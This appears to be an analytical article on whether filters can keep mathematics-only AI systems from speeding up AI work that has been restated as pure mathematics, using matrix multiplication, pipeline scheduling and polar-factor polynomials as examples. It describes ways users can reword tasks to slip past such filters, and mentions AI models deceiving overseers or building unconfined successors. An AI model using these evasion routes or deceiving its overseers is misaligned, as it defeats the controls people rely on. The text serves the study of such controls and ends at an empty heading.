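# Can a Filter Detect AI-Accelerating Problems Posed as Pure Mathematics or Generic Code Optimization?

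## Mathematics-only systems, AI workloads and problem filters

A mathematics-only system is an AI system whose developers train it on, or let it answer, only mathematical or formally specified problems. Some AI safety researchers have proposed such systems, or similar ones, as a way to get useful work from a very capable machine while keeping it away from the subjects in which it could do the most harm. One of those subjects is AI itself, since a system that finds cheaper ways to train and run AI models could speed up the development of its own successors. To prevent this, a developer could filter out problems about machine learning before they reach the system. But much of the work that makes AI cheaper is ordinary mathematics and code optimization, which a person can describe without mentioning AI.

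### The STEM AI proposal

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, described a design of this kind called "STEM AI". Developers would train a model purely on abstract science, technology, engineering and mathematics problems, and use transparency tools, which inspect a model's internal computations, to confirm that it was not reasoning about anything else. The purpose was to keep the model from modelling humans. Hubinger argued that a model without a detailed picture of human behaviour would be far less able to deceive the people in charge of it.

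He referred readers to Kumar and Garrabrant's *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019) for the fuller argument. In its example, engineers ask an AI system to design a city's mass transit network. They try it first on invented cities and find that the designs look good. If the system contains a model of what people approve of, the designs may be good or may only appeal to the people checking them, and the engineers cannot easily tell which. Without such a model, the fact that a design looks good is stronger evidence that it is good. Kumar and Garrabrant compared the problem to a student who prepares from past exam papers, so that a high mark no longer reveals much about knowledge of the subject. They added that a programming mistake is less dangerous in a system that has learnt little about people. For example, reversing the sign of an objective does less damage if the objective concerns puzzles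 than if it concerns human preferences.

Kumar and Garrabrant conceded that even abstract puzzles leak some information about the people who set them, and that there is no obvious way to use an excellent theorem prover to make the future better. Hubinger pointed out that a model that considers only its permitted material could still create other models that consider more. He expected STEM AI to bring large benefits in areas such as protein folding but not to help with alignment (making AI systems do what their makers intend), because alignment requires thinking about humans. STEM AI could therefore make advanced AI much easier to build without making it any safer.

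Hubinger's last worry leads to the dispute about filters. STEM AI excludes humans as a subject and permits everything else, including matrix arithmetic. A developer who also wants to stop the system from speeding up AI must separate the problems in mathematics and engineering that serve AI from those that do not. The STEM AI proposal contains no method for doing this. Some other proposals for limited systems restrict agency instead of subject matter. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would estimate probabilities and have no goals of its own.

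### Withholding knowledge and filtering requests

Developers can confine a system to mathematics by training it only on mathematics, or by training it broadly and checking each request before the system answers. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), which covers documented arguments that an AI system is safe, makes a related distinction between intrinsic limits, which rest on what the system cannot or will not do, and control-based limits, such as a disabled tool or network connection. One of its categories is the "knowledge-limited" system, which cannot access or infer information beyond its authorised or trained domain.

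The word "infer" makes that a demanding standard. A model trained on no papers about neural networks may still find a faster way to multiply matrices, because the problem statement can contain everything needed to solve it. Withholding knowledge of AI would make it harder for the model to recognize why the answer matters, but would not stop it from finding the answer for someone who already knows. Filtering leaves the model's abilities unchanged and depends entirely on recognizing the request.

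Whether a problem filter helps also depends on which danger the developer wants to prevent. People may use the system to speed up AI, for instance by submitting problems from their own company's training software, or the system may start improving itself without being asked. For self-improvement, the relevant safeguard in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* is the "goal-limited" system, which lacks persistent goals, cannot modify itself and does not start tasks of its own outside a defined session. Such a system offers little protection against a person who submits a well-chosen problem. A filter on submitted problems also does little about Hubinger's confined model that creates an unconfined one, since the new model would arise during work on a problem that had already passed. The filter therefore mainly protects against use by people, and it addresses self-improvement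 only if the developer also applies it to tasks the system sets itself.

### What training an AI model computes

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its input, a list of numbers, by a table of adjustable numbers called weights, then passes the results through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. Because the network handles many inputs at once, the main step in a layer is multiplying two matrices, Y = XW, where X holds the inputs and W the weights.

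In each training cycle, the network processes some examples, the training program measures the error in its output, and a backward pass works out how much each weight contributed to that error. The program then shifts every weight slightly to reduce the error. If G is the error signal that reaches a layer's output, the backward pass needs two further matrix multiplications: XᵀG gives the correction to the weights, and GWᵀ carries the signal to the previous layer. For each piece of training text, each of the three matrix multiplications takes about one multiplication and one addition per weight, so together they take about six operations per weight. A model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion pieces of text would need about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. A chip that performed 10¹⁵ operations a second would take about 190 years, so developers spread the work across thousands of chips.

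Small savings on such a bill are worth a great deal, and engineers look for them at several levels. One is the kernel, a small program that performs one heavy operation, such as matrix multiplication, on a particular chip. Its speed depends heavily on how it moves data. A chip has a little fast memory beside its arithmetic units and much more slow memory further away, and a poorly written kernel leaves the arithmetic units idle while data moves between the two. A good kernel cuts the matrices into blocks that fit in the fast memory and uses each number many times before discarding it. It computes the same result faster, apart from rounding differences.

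A scheduling heuristic is a rule for deciding which job runs on which machine and when. Finding the best possible schedule is usually impractical, so engineers settle for a rule that does well in most cases. Chips that train one model together must exchange partial results, so those that finish early sit idle until the rest catch up. Elsewhere in the data centre, processors can sit idle because their machine has no free memory for another job.

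Tensor decomposition means writing a multi-dimensional array of numbers (a tensor) as a sum of simple product terms. Its connection with AI is less obvious than that of a kernel. Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Lectures on AI for Mathematics*, explain that the multiplication of two 2 × 2 matrices corresponds to a 4 × 4 × 4 array. An entry of the array is 1 if the product of a given entry of the first matrix and a given entry of the second contributes to a given entry of the answer, and 0 otherwise. Eight of the 64 entries are 1, and they match the eight multiplications of the schoolbook method. A decomposition has the form

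T = u₁⊗v₁⊗w₁ + u₂⊗v₂⊗w₂ + … + u_R⊗v_R⊗w_R,

where every u, v and w is a list of four numbers and the symbol ⊗ means that all their entries are multiplied together in every combination. Each term corresponds to one multiplication in an algorithm, so a decomposition with fewer terms gives an algorithm with fewer multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found one with seven terms. Applied over and over to the blocks of a larger n × n matrix, his method needs a number of multiplications that grows as about n^2.81, where the schoolbook method needs n³. Whether this saves time in practice depends on the extra additions and on memory traffic, so a shorter decomposition is only a candidate for a faster program.

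Automated searches for such improvements need an evaluator, a program that scores each candidate solution. Chen and Jiang give the example of FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that discovered new cap sets, which are collections of points in a grid with no three on a line. In FunSearch, a language model proposes programs, the evaluator runs and scores them, and the best ones go back to the model to build on in the next round. This loop works on anything an evaluator can score, including the running time of a kernel, and DeepMind's later AlphaEvolve has been used for both pure mathematics and computing infrastructure.

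### The problem-level filter

An AI-accelerating task is one whose solution makes training or running AI models faster or cheaper. A problem-level filter accepts or rejects a task based on its text, data and scoring program, without information about who is asking or why. The hard case is the abstracted problem, a task that someone has restated without mentioning AI. For example, the task of writing a kernel for a neural network might become a puzzle about moving blocks of numbers between a small store and a large one as efficiently as possible.

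The filter makes a false positive when it blocks a harmless task, such as a physicist's question about gravity that contains the word "tensor", and a false negative when it lets a targeted task through. Most filters assign each task a score and block everything above a threshold, so lowering the threshold catches more targeted tasks but also blocks more harmless ones. Accuracy alone is a poor measure of a filter. If one task in a thousand were AI-accelerating, a filter that blocked nothing would be 99.9% accurate but would miss every targeted task.

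The two kinds of error also do different harm. A false positive blocks legitimate work by a mathematician or engineer, who can complain or go elsewhere, but a false negative may release an algorithm that its recipient can copy and use indefinitely, even if the filter is later improved. Anthropic already faces this trade-off, since it has deployed a filter against AI-development requests on its general model Claude Fable 5.

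### Mathematical AI in late 2026

Few well-known systems come close to the confinement that Hubinger described, but AlphaGeometry, also from DeepMind, does. According to Chen and Jiang, its developers trained it on more than 100 million synthetic geometry problems from a random theorem generator, and it solved 25 of 30 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. DeepMind's AlphaTensor is even narrower, but its only subject is how to decompose matrix multiplication, the operation that accounts for most of the computation in AI training.

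Other systems are harder to classify. In a 2025 essay for Asterisk, Adam Marblestone described Peano, a research system from Stanford that starts from a fixed set of permitted steps and has learnt rules of algebra without imitating human proofs. He also described AlphaProof, which writes proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. AlphaProof answers only mathematical questions, but DeepMind used a version of its general language model Gemini to translate human mathematics into Lean for its training. Marblestone's broader point favours confinement. A computer can check whether a proof is valid, so a system can learn from its own attempts without human judges.

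In 2020 Hubinger left open whether machine learning would be strong at science and mathematics compared with other domains. It has turned out to be very strong at mathematics, but many of the most striking results have come from general models. In 2025 OpenAI reported that a general-purpose model had achieved a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), and one of the company's researchers said the model had received "very little IMO-specific work" (The Decoder, *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems*, 2025). A year later, Howlett (2026) reported in *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* that OpenAI had used GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model it was releasing to the public, to prove the cycle double cover conjecture, which was more than 50 years old.

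In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an internal model to which it had given about 4,000 problems, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. OpenAI attributed nearly all of them to a single agent answering a single prompt. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants outsiders to treat that claim as unverified until they can replicate it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with an internal version of Claude. Members of the Lean community certified the proof of the classical hypothesis the next day, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Outsiders can't easily judge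 how far the companies had specialized these unreleased models, so GPT-5.6 Sol is a clearer example.

Some of the new mathematics is about how much computation problems require. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) includes work on arithmetic circuit complexity, the study of how few additions and multiplications a calculation requires. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reported that in October the company also announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how fast any algorithm can solve a certain problem. These results may not have made AI any cheaper, since theoretical gains of this sort often bring no benefit at the sizes engineers work with, but a rule that admitted only pure mathematics would admit all of them.

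General language models are trained on huge amounts of human writing, including machine-learning research, so a developer who wants to confine one to safe mathematics cannot rely on withholding knowledge and has to control how people use it. A filter would see only a task's text, data and evaluator, and the person submitting the task may have removed every reference to AI. The question is whether the filter can still separate AI-accelerating tasks from other mathematics and code optimization with few enough false positives and false negatives to be useful.

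## The case that the purpose cannot be read from the problem

The most pessimistic answer is that no filter can do this reliably, however capable it is, because the information it needs is missing from its input. The same equations may describe a step in training a neural network and a step in a physics calculation, and nothing in them records which of the two a person has in mind. In numbered steps, the argument runs:

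1. Much of the work of making AI cheaper reduces to problems that have standard mathematical statements with no reference to AI.
2. A problem-level filter has only the problem as input, so it gives identical problems the same verdict.
3. People pose the same statements for reasons that have nothing to do with AI.
4. For any such statement, therefore, the filter must block both uses or pass both.

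This version of the argument is a reconstruction. The evidence for steps 1 and 3 comes from papers on algorithms and training software, which were written to solve engineering problems, not to assess filters. Step 2 and the conclusion are matters of logic.

Step 2 follows from the definition of the filter. If x is everything the filter receives, its verdict f(x) depends only on x. A filter that made random choices would still give identical problems the same chance of rejection. Making the filter more intelligent doesn't help. It might work out that a solution to x could speed up AI training, but that is just as true when a physicist submits x.

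A filter may still be useful even if it cannot read purpose from the problem, but the developer must choose which errors to accept. Suppose 100 people submit the same statement and 30 of them want the answer for AI training. Blocking the statement turns away the 70 with other purposes, and passing it serves the 30, so no filter can average fewer than 30 errors on that statement. If 99 of the 100 wanted it for AI, blocking it would turn away only one person with another purpose. A developer might even decide that purpose is irrelevant, since a physicist who publishes a faster algorithm also gives it to every AI company. The filter would then block anything with a possible use in AI, and the harm would depend on how much other mathematics it also blocked.

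Steps 1 and 3 are empirical claims, so they need examples. Step 1 is limited to "much" AI research because some of it is hard to restate. Testing a new network design, for instance, usually requires training a network with that design, so the evaluator would contain the network. The examples that support the argument are subproblems that someone has already separated from the training process.

The search tools don't reveal the purpose either. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) note in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* that systems like FunSearch have produced strong results in mathematical constructions, scheduling heuristics and kernels for graphics processors (GPUs), the chips on which most AI training runs. Their own collection of 121 runs covers six mathematical tasks, such as packing circles, and ten programming contest problems. Only the task description and the evaluator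 change between uses, so a developer can't keep AI work out by forbidding one style of search.

### Matrix multiplication as a tensor

The multiplication of two small matrices gives the cleanest example, because the whole task fits into an array of zeros and ones. Number the entries of each 2 × 2 matrix from 1 to 4, reading along the rows. The schoolbook method computes

c₁ = a₁b₁ + a₂b₃  
c₂ = a₁b₂ + a₂b₄  
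c₃ = a₃b₁ + a₄b₃  
c₄ = a₃b₂ + a₄b₄

and so needs eight multiplications. Strassen's method forms seven products of sums:

m₁ = (a₁ + a₄)(b₁ + b₄)  
m₂ = (a₃ + a₄)b₁  
m₃ = a₁(b₂ − b₄)  
m₄ = a₄(b₃ − b₁)  
m₅ = (a₁ + a₂)b₄  
m₆ = (a₃ − a₁)(b₁ + b₂)  
m₇ = (a₂ − a₄)(b₃ + b₄)

The answer then needs only additions and subtractions:

c₁ = m₁ + m₄ − m₅ + m₇  
c₂ = m₃ + m₅  
c₃ = m₂ + m₄  
c₄ = m₁ − m₂ + m₃ + m₆

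The second line is easy to check. Adding m₃ and m₅ gives a₁b₂ − a₁b₄ + a₁b₄ + a₂b₄, and the two middle terms cancel.

Saving one multiplication in eight matters because the method also works on matrices larger than 2 × 2. The formulas never reverse the order of an a and a b, so they remain correct when each entry is itself a matrix. A program can cut a large matrix into four blocks, apply the seven products to the blocks, and compute each product in the same way. The exponent of about 2.81 is log₂ 7, because the number of multiplications grows by a factor of seven instead of eight every time the side of the matrix doubles. For a matrix with 1,024 rows and columns, which can be halved ten times, Strassen's method needs about 282 million multiplications and the schoolbook method about 1,074 million. But Strassen's method needs 18 additions or subtractions at each level, where the schoolbook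 method needs four.

Each of the seven products is one term in a decomposition of the multiplication tensor. For m₂, the lists u = (0, 0, 1, 1) and v = (1, 0, 0, 0) represent the factors a₃ + a₄ and b₁, and w = (0, 0, 1, −1) shows that the product is added to c₃ and subtracted from c₄. Seven terms, each with three lists of four numbers, give 84 unknowns, and the tensor has 64 entries to match. Someone could therefore submit the task without mentioning AI or matrices, as a request for 84 numbers, each −1, 0 or 1, that satisfy 64 given equations.

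DeepMind's AlphaTensor, presented in 2022, treated the problem as a single-player game that starts from the multiplication tensor. On each move the player chooses three lists, u, v and w, and the program subtracts their product u⊗v⊗w from the tensor. The player wins when only zeros remain. Each move corresponds to one multiplication in the resulting algorithm, so DeepMind set the reward to favour short games. Chen and Jiang describe the player as a neural network combined with Monte Carlo tree search, a method that explores promising sequences of moves before choosing one. AlphaTensor found Strassen's seven products on its own, and for some larger matrices it found methods with fewer multiplications than any previously known.

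In the basic version of the game, AlphaTensor received no description of what the arrays were for, though DeepMind also ran a variant that rewarded speed on particular chips. The task also does not require a system built by an AI company. *Fast Matrix Multiplication Without Tears* (2023) reports that AlphaTensor's training took a week on 64 of Google's own processors, and uses constraint programming instead. In this method, a general-purpose solver looks for values that satisfy a list of conditions.

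The 64 equations contain none of the work needed to use their answer for AI. Before posing the problem, a person has to know that matrix multiplication accounts for most of the computation in training, and choose what size of block to decompose. After solving it, they have to turn the seven or more products into a kernel, test whether it is any faster in practice, and check that rounding errors stay small enough for training.

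Someone with a different use in mind would submit the same equations. *ChatGPT is not all you need* (2023), a review of generative AI models, notes that a more efficient method of matrix multiplication affects computations "from neural networks to scientific computing routines". Strassen's interest in 1969 had nothing to do with language models, and mathematicians still study for its own sake the question of how few multiplications are possible. The tensor for a given block size is identical for all these purposes. For this task, steps 1 and 3 hold exactly.

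### Training on several chips as a job schedule

A large network does not fit into the memory of one chip, so engineers often cut it into consecutive groups of layers, or stages, and give each stage its own chip. This is pipeline parallelism. To keep more than one chip busy at a time, the training program divides each batch of examples into micro-batches and sends them through one after another. With four stages and eight micro-batches, the forward pass looks like this, if every stage takes one time slot per micro-batch:

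| Slot | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | – | – | – |
| Stage 2 | – | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | – | – |
| Stage 3 | – | – | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | – |
| Stage 4 | – | – | – | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

Each chip works for eight of the 11 slots and is idle for the other three, or 27% of the time. Engineers call this idle time the bubble. *GPipe* (2018), which introduced a widely used version of the method, gives the idle share as (K − 1)/(M + K − 1) for K stages and M micro-batches, which is 3/11 here. The backward pass runs through the stages in the opposite direction and has the same shape, so adding it does not change the share. Some later work, including *Breadth-First Pipeline Parallelism* (2022), divides idle time by working time instead, which gives 3/8 for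 the same schedule.

Cutting the same examples into 32 smaller micro-batches would reduce the idle share to 3/35, or about 9%. But more micro-batches also mean more messages between chips. In simulations, Barley, Leis and colleagues (2026) found that using more micro-batches could make the whole run longer on a slow network (*A Tabular Schedule Abstraction for Communication-Aware Evaluation of Pipeline-Parallel LLM Training*). Engineers have therefore looked for better ways to order the work.

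That search can be described without mentioning neural networks. Eight identical jobs must pass through machines 1 to 4 in order and then return through them from 4 to 1. Each machine can work on only one job at a time. The person supplies the time for each visit and for moving a job between neighbouring machines. Each machine has limited storage space, and a job takes up some of it from its first visit until it comes back. The task is to find the order of work that finishes all eight jobs soonest.

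In this restatement, the machines are chips, the jobs are micro-batches and the storage space is chip memory, which holds intermediate results until the backward pass needs them. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *OptPipe*, turned essentially this problem into a mixed-integer linear programme, a set of linear inequalities in which some unknowns can take any value and others must be 0 or 1. One family of inequalities has the form

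E(i, j) ≥ E(i − 1, j) + t + T(i, j),

where E(i, j) is the moment at which machine i finishes the first visit of job j, T(i, j) is the length of that visit, and t is the time needed to move a job from one machine to the next. For each pair of operations on the same machine, a 0-or-1 unknown decides which goes first. Other inequalities keep the stored material within the limit and allow the solver to move some of it to a warehouse and fetch it back, which in reality means copying data from the GPU to the computer's ordinary memory. The quantity to minimize is the makespan, the usual term in scheduling for the time from the first start to the last finish.

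Li and colleagues passed the inequalities to Gurobi, a commercial general-purpose optimization solver. Their software first ran a few rounds of training to measure the time and memory each operation needed, and later translated the solver's answer into instructions for the GPUs. The solver ran on ordinary processors while training continued, and the software could switch to a better schedule whenever the solver found one. A person could do the same by hand with an outside mathematics-only system, sending it only the measured numbers and applying the schedule it returned.

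OptPipe helped when memory was tight, but simpler rules often did better when it was plentiful. In a test with four GPUs and a model of 1.5 billion weights, large micro-batches made most existing schedules run out of memory. The one that still worked took about 7.2 seconds per training step, compared with about 4.4 for OptPipe. With a model of 3.6 billion weights and small micro-batches, an older method took 1.11 seconds and OptPipe took 1.36. Gurobi usually found the best schedule for four GPUs within the five-minute limit, but it often ran out of time for 16 GPUs.

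The older method, from *Zero Bubble Pipeline Parallelism* (Qi, Wan and colleagues, 2024), shows how much can be gained by changing the problem statement before any solver runs. A layer's backward pass has two matrix multiplications. The next chip has to wait only for the one that carries the error signal back. The other computes the correction to the weights, which is not needed until the end of the step. Earlier schedules treated the two as one block. Qi and colleagues separated them, so that a chip could do the second multiplication when it would otherwise be idle. In terms of machines and jobs, each return visit has an urgent part and a part that can be postponed.

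If the forward operation and both parts of the backward pass take one unit of time each, a chip in the example works for 24 units. With the common older schedule, it also sits idle for nine more. Qi and colleagues designed two schedules by hand. The first cuts the idle time to three units and the second to zero, but the second requires the first chip to hold the intermediate results of seven micro-batches instead of four. For unequal times, they wrote a search program whose inputs are the number of stages and micro-batches, the memory limit, and estimates of the running and transfer times. They also formulated the problem so that an off-the-shelf integer-programming solver could handle it at moderate sizes. On 32 GPUs with a model of 28.3 billion weights, the new schedules raised the number of training examples per GPU per second from 0.76 to 0.87 with almost the same memory, and to 0.99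 with much more. The error after each training step matched the older schedule's to the last bit.

Factories have long had to decide which job goes on which machine. To speed up the solver, Li and colleagues added a standard constraint from factory scheduling (if A comes before B and B before C, then A comes before C), and one of the works they cite for it is a 1993 paper on job scheduling in manufacturing. Chip schedules and factory schedules therefore share a type of problem and a set of methods, but this does not show that any factory needs this particular schedule, in which identical jobs return through every machine in reverse and the last part of each job can be postponed. Step 3 is therefore weaker here than for the multiplication tensor. A filter that blocked the whole type would stop a lot of industrial planning, but one that blocked only this pattern might stop rather little.

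### Polynomials for the matrix sign function

The last example comes from numerical analysis, the study of methods for calculating with limited precision. The sign function turns every positive number into 1 and every negative number into −1. A computer can approximate it with multiplication and addition alone by repeating the rule

x → 1.5x − 0.5x³.

Starting from 0.1, successive steps give 0.1495, 0.2226, 0.3284, 0.4748, 0.6587, 0.8452, 0.9659 and 0.9983. The rule is very fast near the end but slow at the start, where each step multiplies a small number by only about 1.5. Reaching 0.1 from 0.001 would take roughly 11 extra steps.

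The same rule works on matrices. The singular values of a matrix are the amounts by which it stretches space in different directions. If X is a matrix whose singular values lie between 0 and 1, replacing X with 1.5X − 0.5XXᵀX applies the rule to every singular value and leaves the directions unchanged. After enough repetitions, all the nonzero singular values are close to 1. The limit is the polar factor of the original matrix, which for a symmetric matrix equals its matrix sign function.

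AI training now uses this calculation in Muon, a method for updating a network's weights. An ordinary training program keeps a running average M of recent corrections to a weight matrix and moves the weights a little in the direction −M. Muon moves them in the direction −polar(M) instead, so that the weak directions in the correction count as much as the strong ones. *The Polar Express* (Amsel, Persson and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers have used Muon to train a model with a trillion weights. Muon needs a new polar factor for each weight matrix at every step, so a rule that reaches a usable answer in fewer repetitions is useful.

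Amsel and colleagues looked for the best polynomials to use in place of the fixed rule. They allowed a different polynomial at each step and asked which sequence p₁, p₂, …, p_T makes the worst error

max |1 − p_T(…p₂(p₁(x))…)|

as small as possible, over all x between a lower limit ℓ and an upper limit u. Each polynomial may contain only odd powers of x, up to a fixed degree. The problem statement consists of this expression and four numbers: ℓ, u, the degree and the number of steps T. It belongs to approximation theory, and the central theorem that Amsel and colleagues rely on goes back to Pafnuty Chebyshev in the 1850s.

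They proved that one can choose the polynomials one at a time. The first should bring the whole interval from ℓ to u as close to 1 as possible. This gives a narrower interval, for which one chooses the second polynomial in the same way, and so on. For example, with cubic polynomials and the interval from 0.1 to 1, the best first polynomial is about 3.963x − 3.571x³, which moves 0.1 to 0.393. The best second and third polynomials move it to 0.693 and then 0.928, and every other number in the interval ends up within 0.073 of 1. Three steps of the fixed rule take about as much computation but move 0.1 only to 0.328.

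For training, Amsel and colleagues recommend polynomials of degree five, five or six steps, and a lower limit of 0.001. Muon showed a small but consistent improvement with their polynomials over two earlier sets that others had found by trial and error. On GPT-2-Large, a language model with 774 million weights, it reached a validation loss (a measure of error) of 3.340 after a billion pieces of text, against 3.398 and 3.399 with the earlier sets. In a run with ten billion pieces of text and slightly different settings, the figures were 2.913 against 2.921 and 2.919.

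People supplied most of what made this an AI result before and after the search for the polynomials, and the search itself needed none of that background. Before it, someone had to invent Muon and test it by training networks, which is not a problem in approximation theory. Amsel and colleagues took Muon's update rule as given, but they had to decide to allow only matrix multiplications, because GPUs are poor at the alternatives, and to guess a lower limit that suited the 16-bit numbers common in AI training. After the search, they adjusted the polynomials slightly to guard against rounding errors and put the coefficients into the training program.

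Researchers in other fields needed polar factors long before Muon existed. Amsel and colleagues list uses in electronic structure calculations in chemistry, in lattice quantum chromodynamics (the simulation of quarks on a grid), and in rotating one set of points to match another. A 2014 manuscript by Jie Chen and Edmond Chow already contained the cubic version of the method, for matrix sign calculations in general. Cryptographers working on homomorphic encryption, which allows a computer to calculate with encrypted data, independently found a similar way to approximate the sign function using several polynomials. They too needed a method that used only additions and multiplications. A filter that blocked this kind of request would have stopped Chen and Chow ten years before Muon.

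### When the problems are not identical

The argument holds strictly only when two people submit the same problem. If their problems differ at all, in the text, the data or the evaluator, step 2 no longer guarantees the same verdict, and the difference may be evidence of the purpose. Only the multiplication tensor is certain to be the same in every field. The factory manager and the AI engineer share a type of scheduling problem but have different numbers to put into it. Amsel and colleagues say that the requirements of deep learning "differ sharply from classical settings" for the polar factor, since training favours a fast, rough answer where scientific computing may need 16 correct digits. A filter could use such differences even if no word in the request referred to AI. It would sometimes be wrong, as every filter is, but the strict argument shows only that errors are unavoidable on statements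 that different users share. It does not settle whether anyone can build a reliable filter for the remaining cases.

The usual reply is that the person who submits a problem also chooses its details, and can remove the ones that reveal the purpose. Sometimes the answer is just as useful without them. Multiplying every duration in a schedule by the same factor doesn't change the best order of work, so an engineer can replace milliseconds with minutes. The purpose of the polynomial search can also be hidden. Each polynomial depends only on the ones before it, so the best sequence of five steps is also the beginning of the best sequence of ten. Someone who needs a rough answer for Muon can ask for ten steps and near-perfect accuracy, as a physicist might, and use the first five. The problem doesn't have to mention 16-bit arithmetic either, because Amsel and colleagues computed their coefficients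 in high precision and used the lower precision only when applying them. The lower limit and the restriction to polynomials would still be clues, but the cryptographers' problem has a similar restriction.

Other details are harder to leave out. Barley and colleagues wrote schedules as simple tables of workers and time slots, much like the one above, and found that the ranking changed when they simulated the same schedules with communication time included. With eight stages and eight micro-batches, a schedule called Hanayo was 12.7% faster than one called Chimera on a simulated system based on current Nvidia hardware, but 12.3% slower when the chips were ten times faster and the network ten times slower. Chimera also had a smaller bubble than the two simplest schedules in every table comparison, yet the simple schedules finished sooner on the system based on current hardware once there were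 more than 32 micro-batches. These are simulations, not measurements, but they suggest that an engineer who leaves the network out of the question may get the wrong schedule.

The engineer can put the network back in as travel times between machines, still without mentioning AI. But the problem will then contain more numbers from a real cluster and look less like a factory problem. Kernel tuning is tied even more closely to real hardware, because its evaluator often has to time each candidate program on the chip that will run it.

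## The case that a filter can catch enough

Defenders of filters can accept that errors are unavoidable on problems that several fields share. Few safeguards stop a determined expert, but people still use them because most misuse is less skilled. On this view, a developer should judge a filter by how many AI-accelerating tasks it would stop in practice and how much trouble it would cause everyone else. Most of the evidence comes from filters against biological weapons, so it needs some adjustment before it applies to AI development.

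### Raising the cost of misuse

Many companies that sell custom DNA already screen their orders. *How to secure the DNA supply chain*, from the Washington think tank IFP, defends this screening as a way to make misuse harder and allow more time for other defences.

Delay is even more useful against AI acceleration than against pathogens. A developer who filters AI-accelerating tasks is worried about how quickly AI improves, so delay is the whole purpose, whereas a pathogen that arrives a year late can still start a pandemic. Partial success is also worth more. A single pathogen might cause a catastrophe, but training costs fall through many separate savings, so stopping half of them would slow the decline.

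A filter could catch enough even if it missed most abstracted problems. If 80 of every 100 AI-accelerating tasks arrive in their original wording, and the filter catches 90% of those but only 10% of the rest, it would stop 74 of the 100. These numbers are invented, and the 26 tasks that pass may include the most valuable ones, since people take more trouble to reword a problem when the answer matters more to them.

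Restating a task also takes knowledge. A person who wants to pose the polynomial search as approximation theory has to know that Muon computes polar factors, that faster convergence would help, and what range of numbers the polynomials must handle. Someone who knows only that training is slow would have to show the system their training code and ask what to change, and even a crude filter would catch that.

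Forcing people to restate their tasks may also deprive them of the most valuable help. Qi and colleagues gained much of their speed by splitting the backward pass before any solver ran. A person who disguised the unsplit problem as one about scheduling jobs on machines would get only the best schedule with the backward pass left whole. The system would have little reason to suggest splitting the jobs unless it knew they were neural-network training.

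This argument is weakest when applied to AI companies, which have the most to gain. They employ engineers who already know which operations are slow and can state them as mathematics. These engineers could reuse a template for one schedule on the next, and a language model without a filter could do much of the rewriting. The filter would mainly hinder newcomers, small companies, and employees or automated agents that submit tasks without rewording them.

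### Signals inside a task

A filter could look for at least five kinds of evidence in a task. So far, estimates of how much each would contribute rest more on reasoning than on measurement.

Vocabulary is the easiest sign to check. Phrases such as "backward pass" and "learning rate", or variable names from a training program, would catch people who paste in their work without editing it. A user can replace all of these terms in minutes, but a filter that is itself a language model can also recognize a description that avoids them. Many people who use this vocabulary are not speeding up AI. A hospital researcher may want help with a network that sorts X-ray images, and a student may be doing a textbook exercise. Some of the words also have meanings outside AI, such as "transformer" in electrical engineering and "attention" in psychology.

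Array sizes and number formats are less obvious clues to someone who is disguising a task. Language models tend to use a small set of sizes. In the 8-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3, for example, many of the weight matrices measure 4,096 by 14,336. The first number is a power of two that is also used in image and signal processing, but the pair is rare outside AI. Google designed bfloat16, a 16-bit number format, for neural networks, and 4-bit floating-point numbers have few other uses. However, graphics programs also use 16-bit numbers, and some scientists now use low precision to get more speed from the same chips. A filter that checked sizes and formats would catch kernel requests if someone had removed the AI terms but left the numbers unchanged. It would miss the tensor decomposition, because its blocks are tiny and its entries are zeros and ones.

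The target chip matters most for kernels. A request to tune code for Google's own AI processors would be fairly strong evidence of AI work, because people use those chips mostly for neural networks. A request for Nvidia's data-centre GPUs is weaker evidence, because climate scientists and chemists also run simulations on them. A filter that blocked every request to optimize code for these GPUs would shut out much of scientific computing.

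Evaluators probably contain the most information, because an evaluator defines success. One that loads a language model and measures its validation loss leaves little doubt about the subject, and one that compares each candidate with a standard neural-network operation leaves only slightly more. Besides reading the code, a filter could run an evaluator in isolation and record what it loads and measures. Hall describes a similar change in malware detection, where analysts moved from examining what a program looks like to examining what it does when it runs, including which files it modifies and where it connects. Such a filter would still stop harmless work, such as a biologist's search for a better cell classifier. Many evaluators also only check that an answer is correct on random matrices and then time it, and a physicist's evaluator would do the same. A user could also ask the system for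 one candidate at a time and score the candidates privately, but they would then have to run the search loop themselves.

All four of these signals depend on details that a user might remove. The fifth signal would be a match with a list of known AI bottlenecks, such as matrix multiplication for common block sizes, pipeline schedules and polynomials for the polar factor. The filter would check whether a solution to the submitted task would also solve a problem on the list. Only this signal has a good chance of catching a well-abstracted problem, if software can recognize the same problem in different notation. It also overlaps the most with harmless work, because it would flag chemists and cryptographers who need the same polynomials. People who know which problems belong on the list would have to update it constantly. AI companies treat many of their bottlenecks as trade secrets, and their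 competitors could learn from a public list where to look.

Several weak signals can together make a strong one, so a filter should weigh the whole task and not block on any one feature. For example, if a certain array size were ten times as common in AI-accelerating tasks as in others, and a certain number format 20 times as common, the two together would be 200 times as common, assuming they occurred independently. They probably don't, so the real figure could be quite different.

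### How current classifiers work

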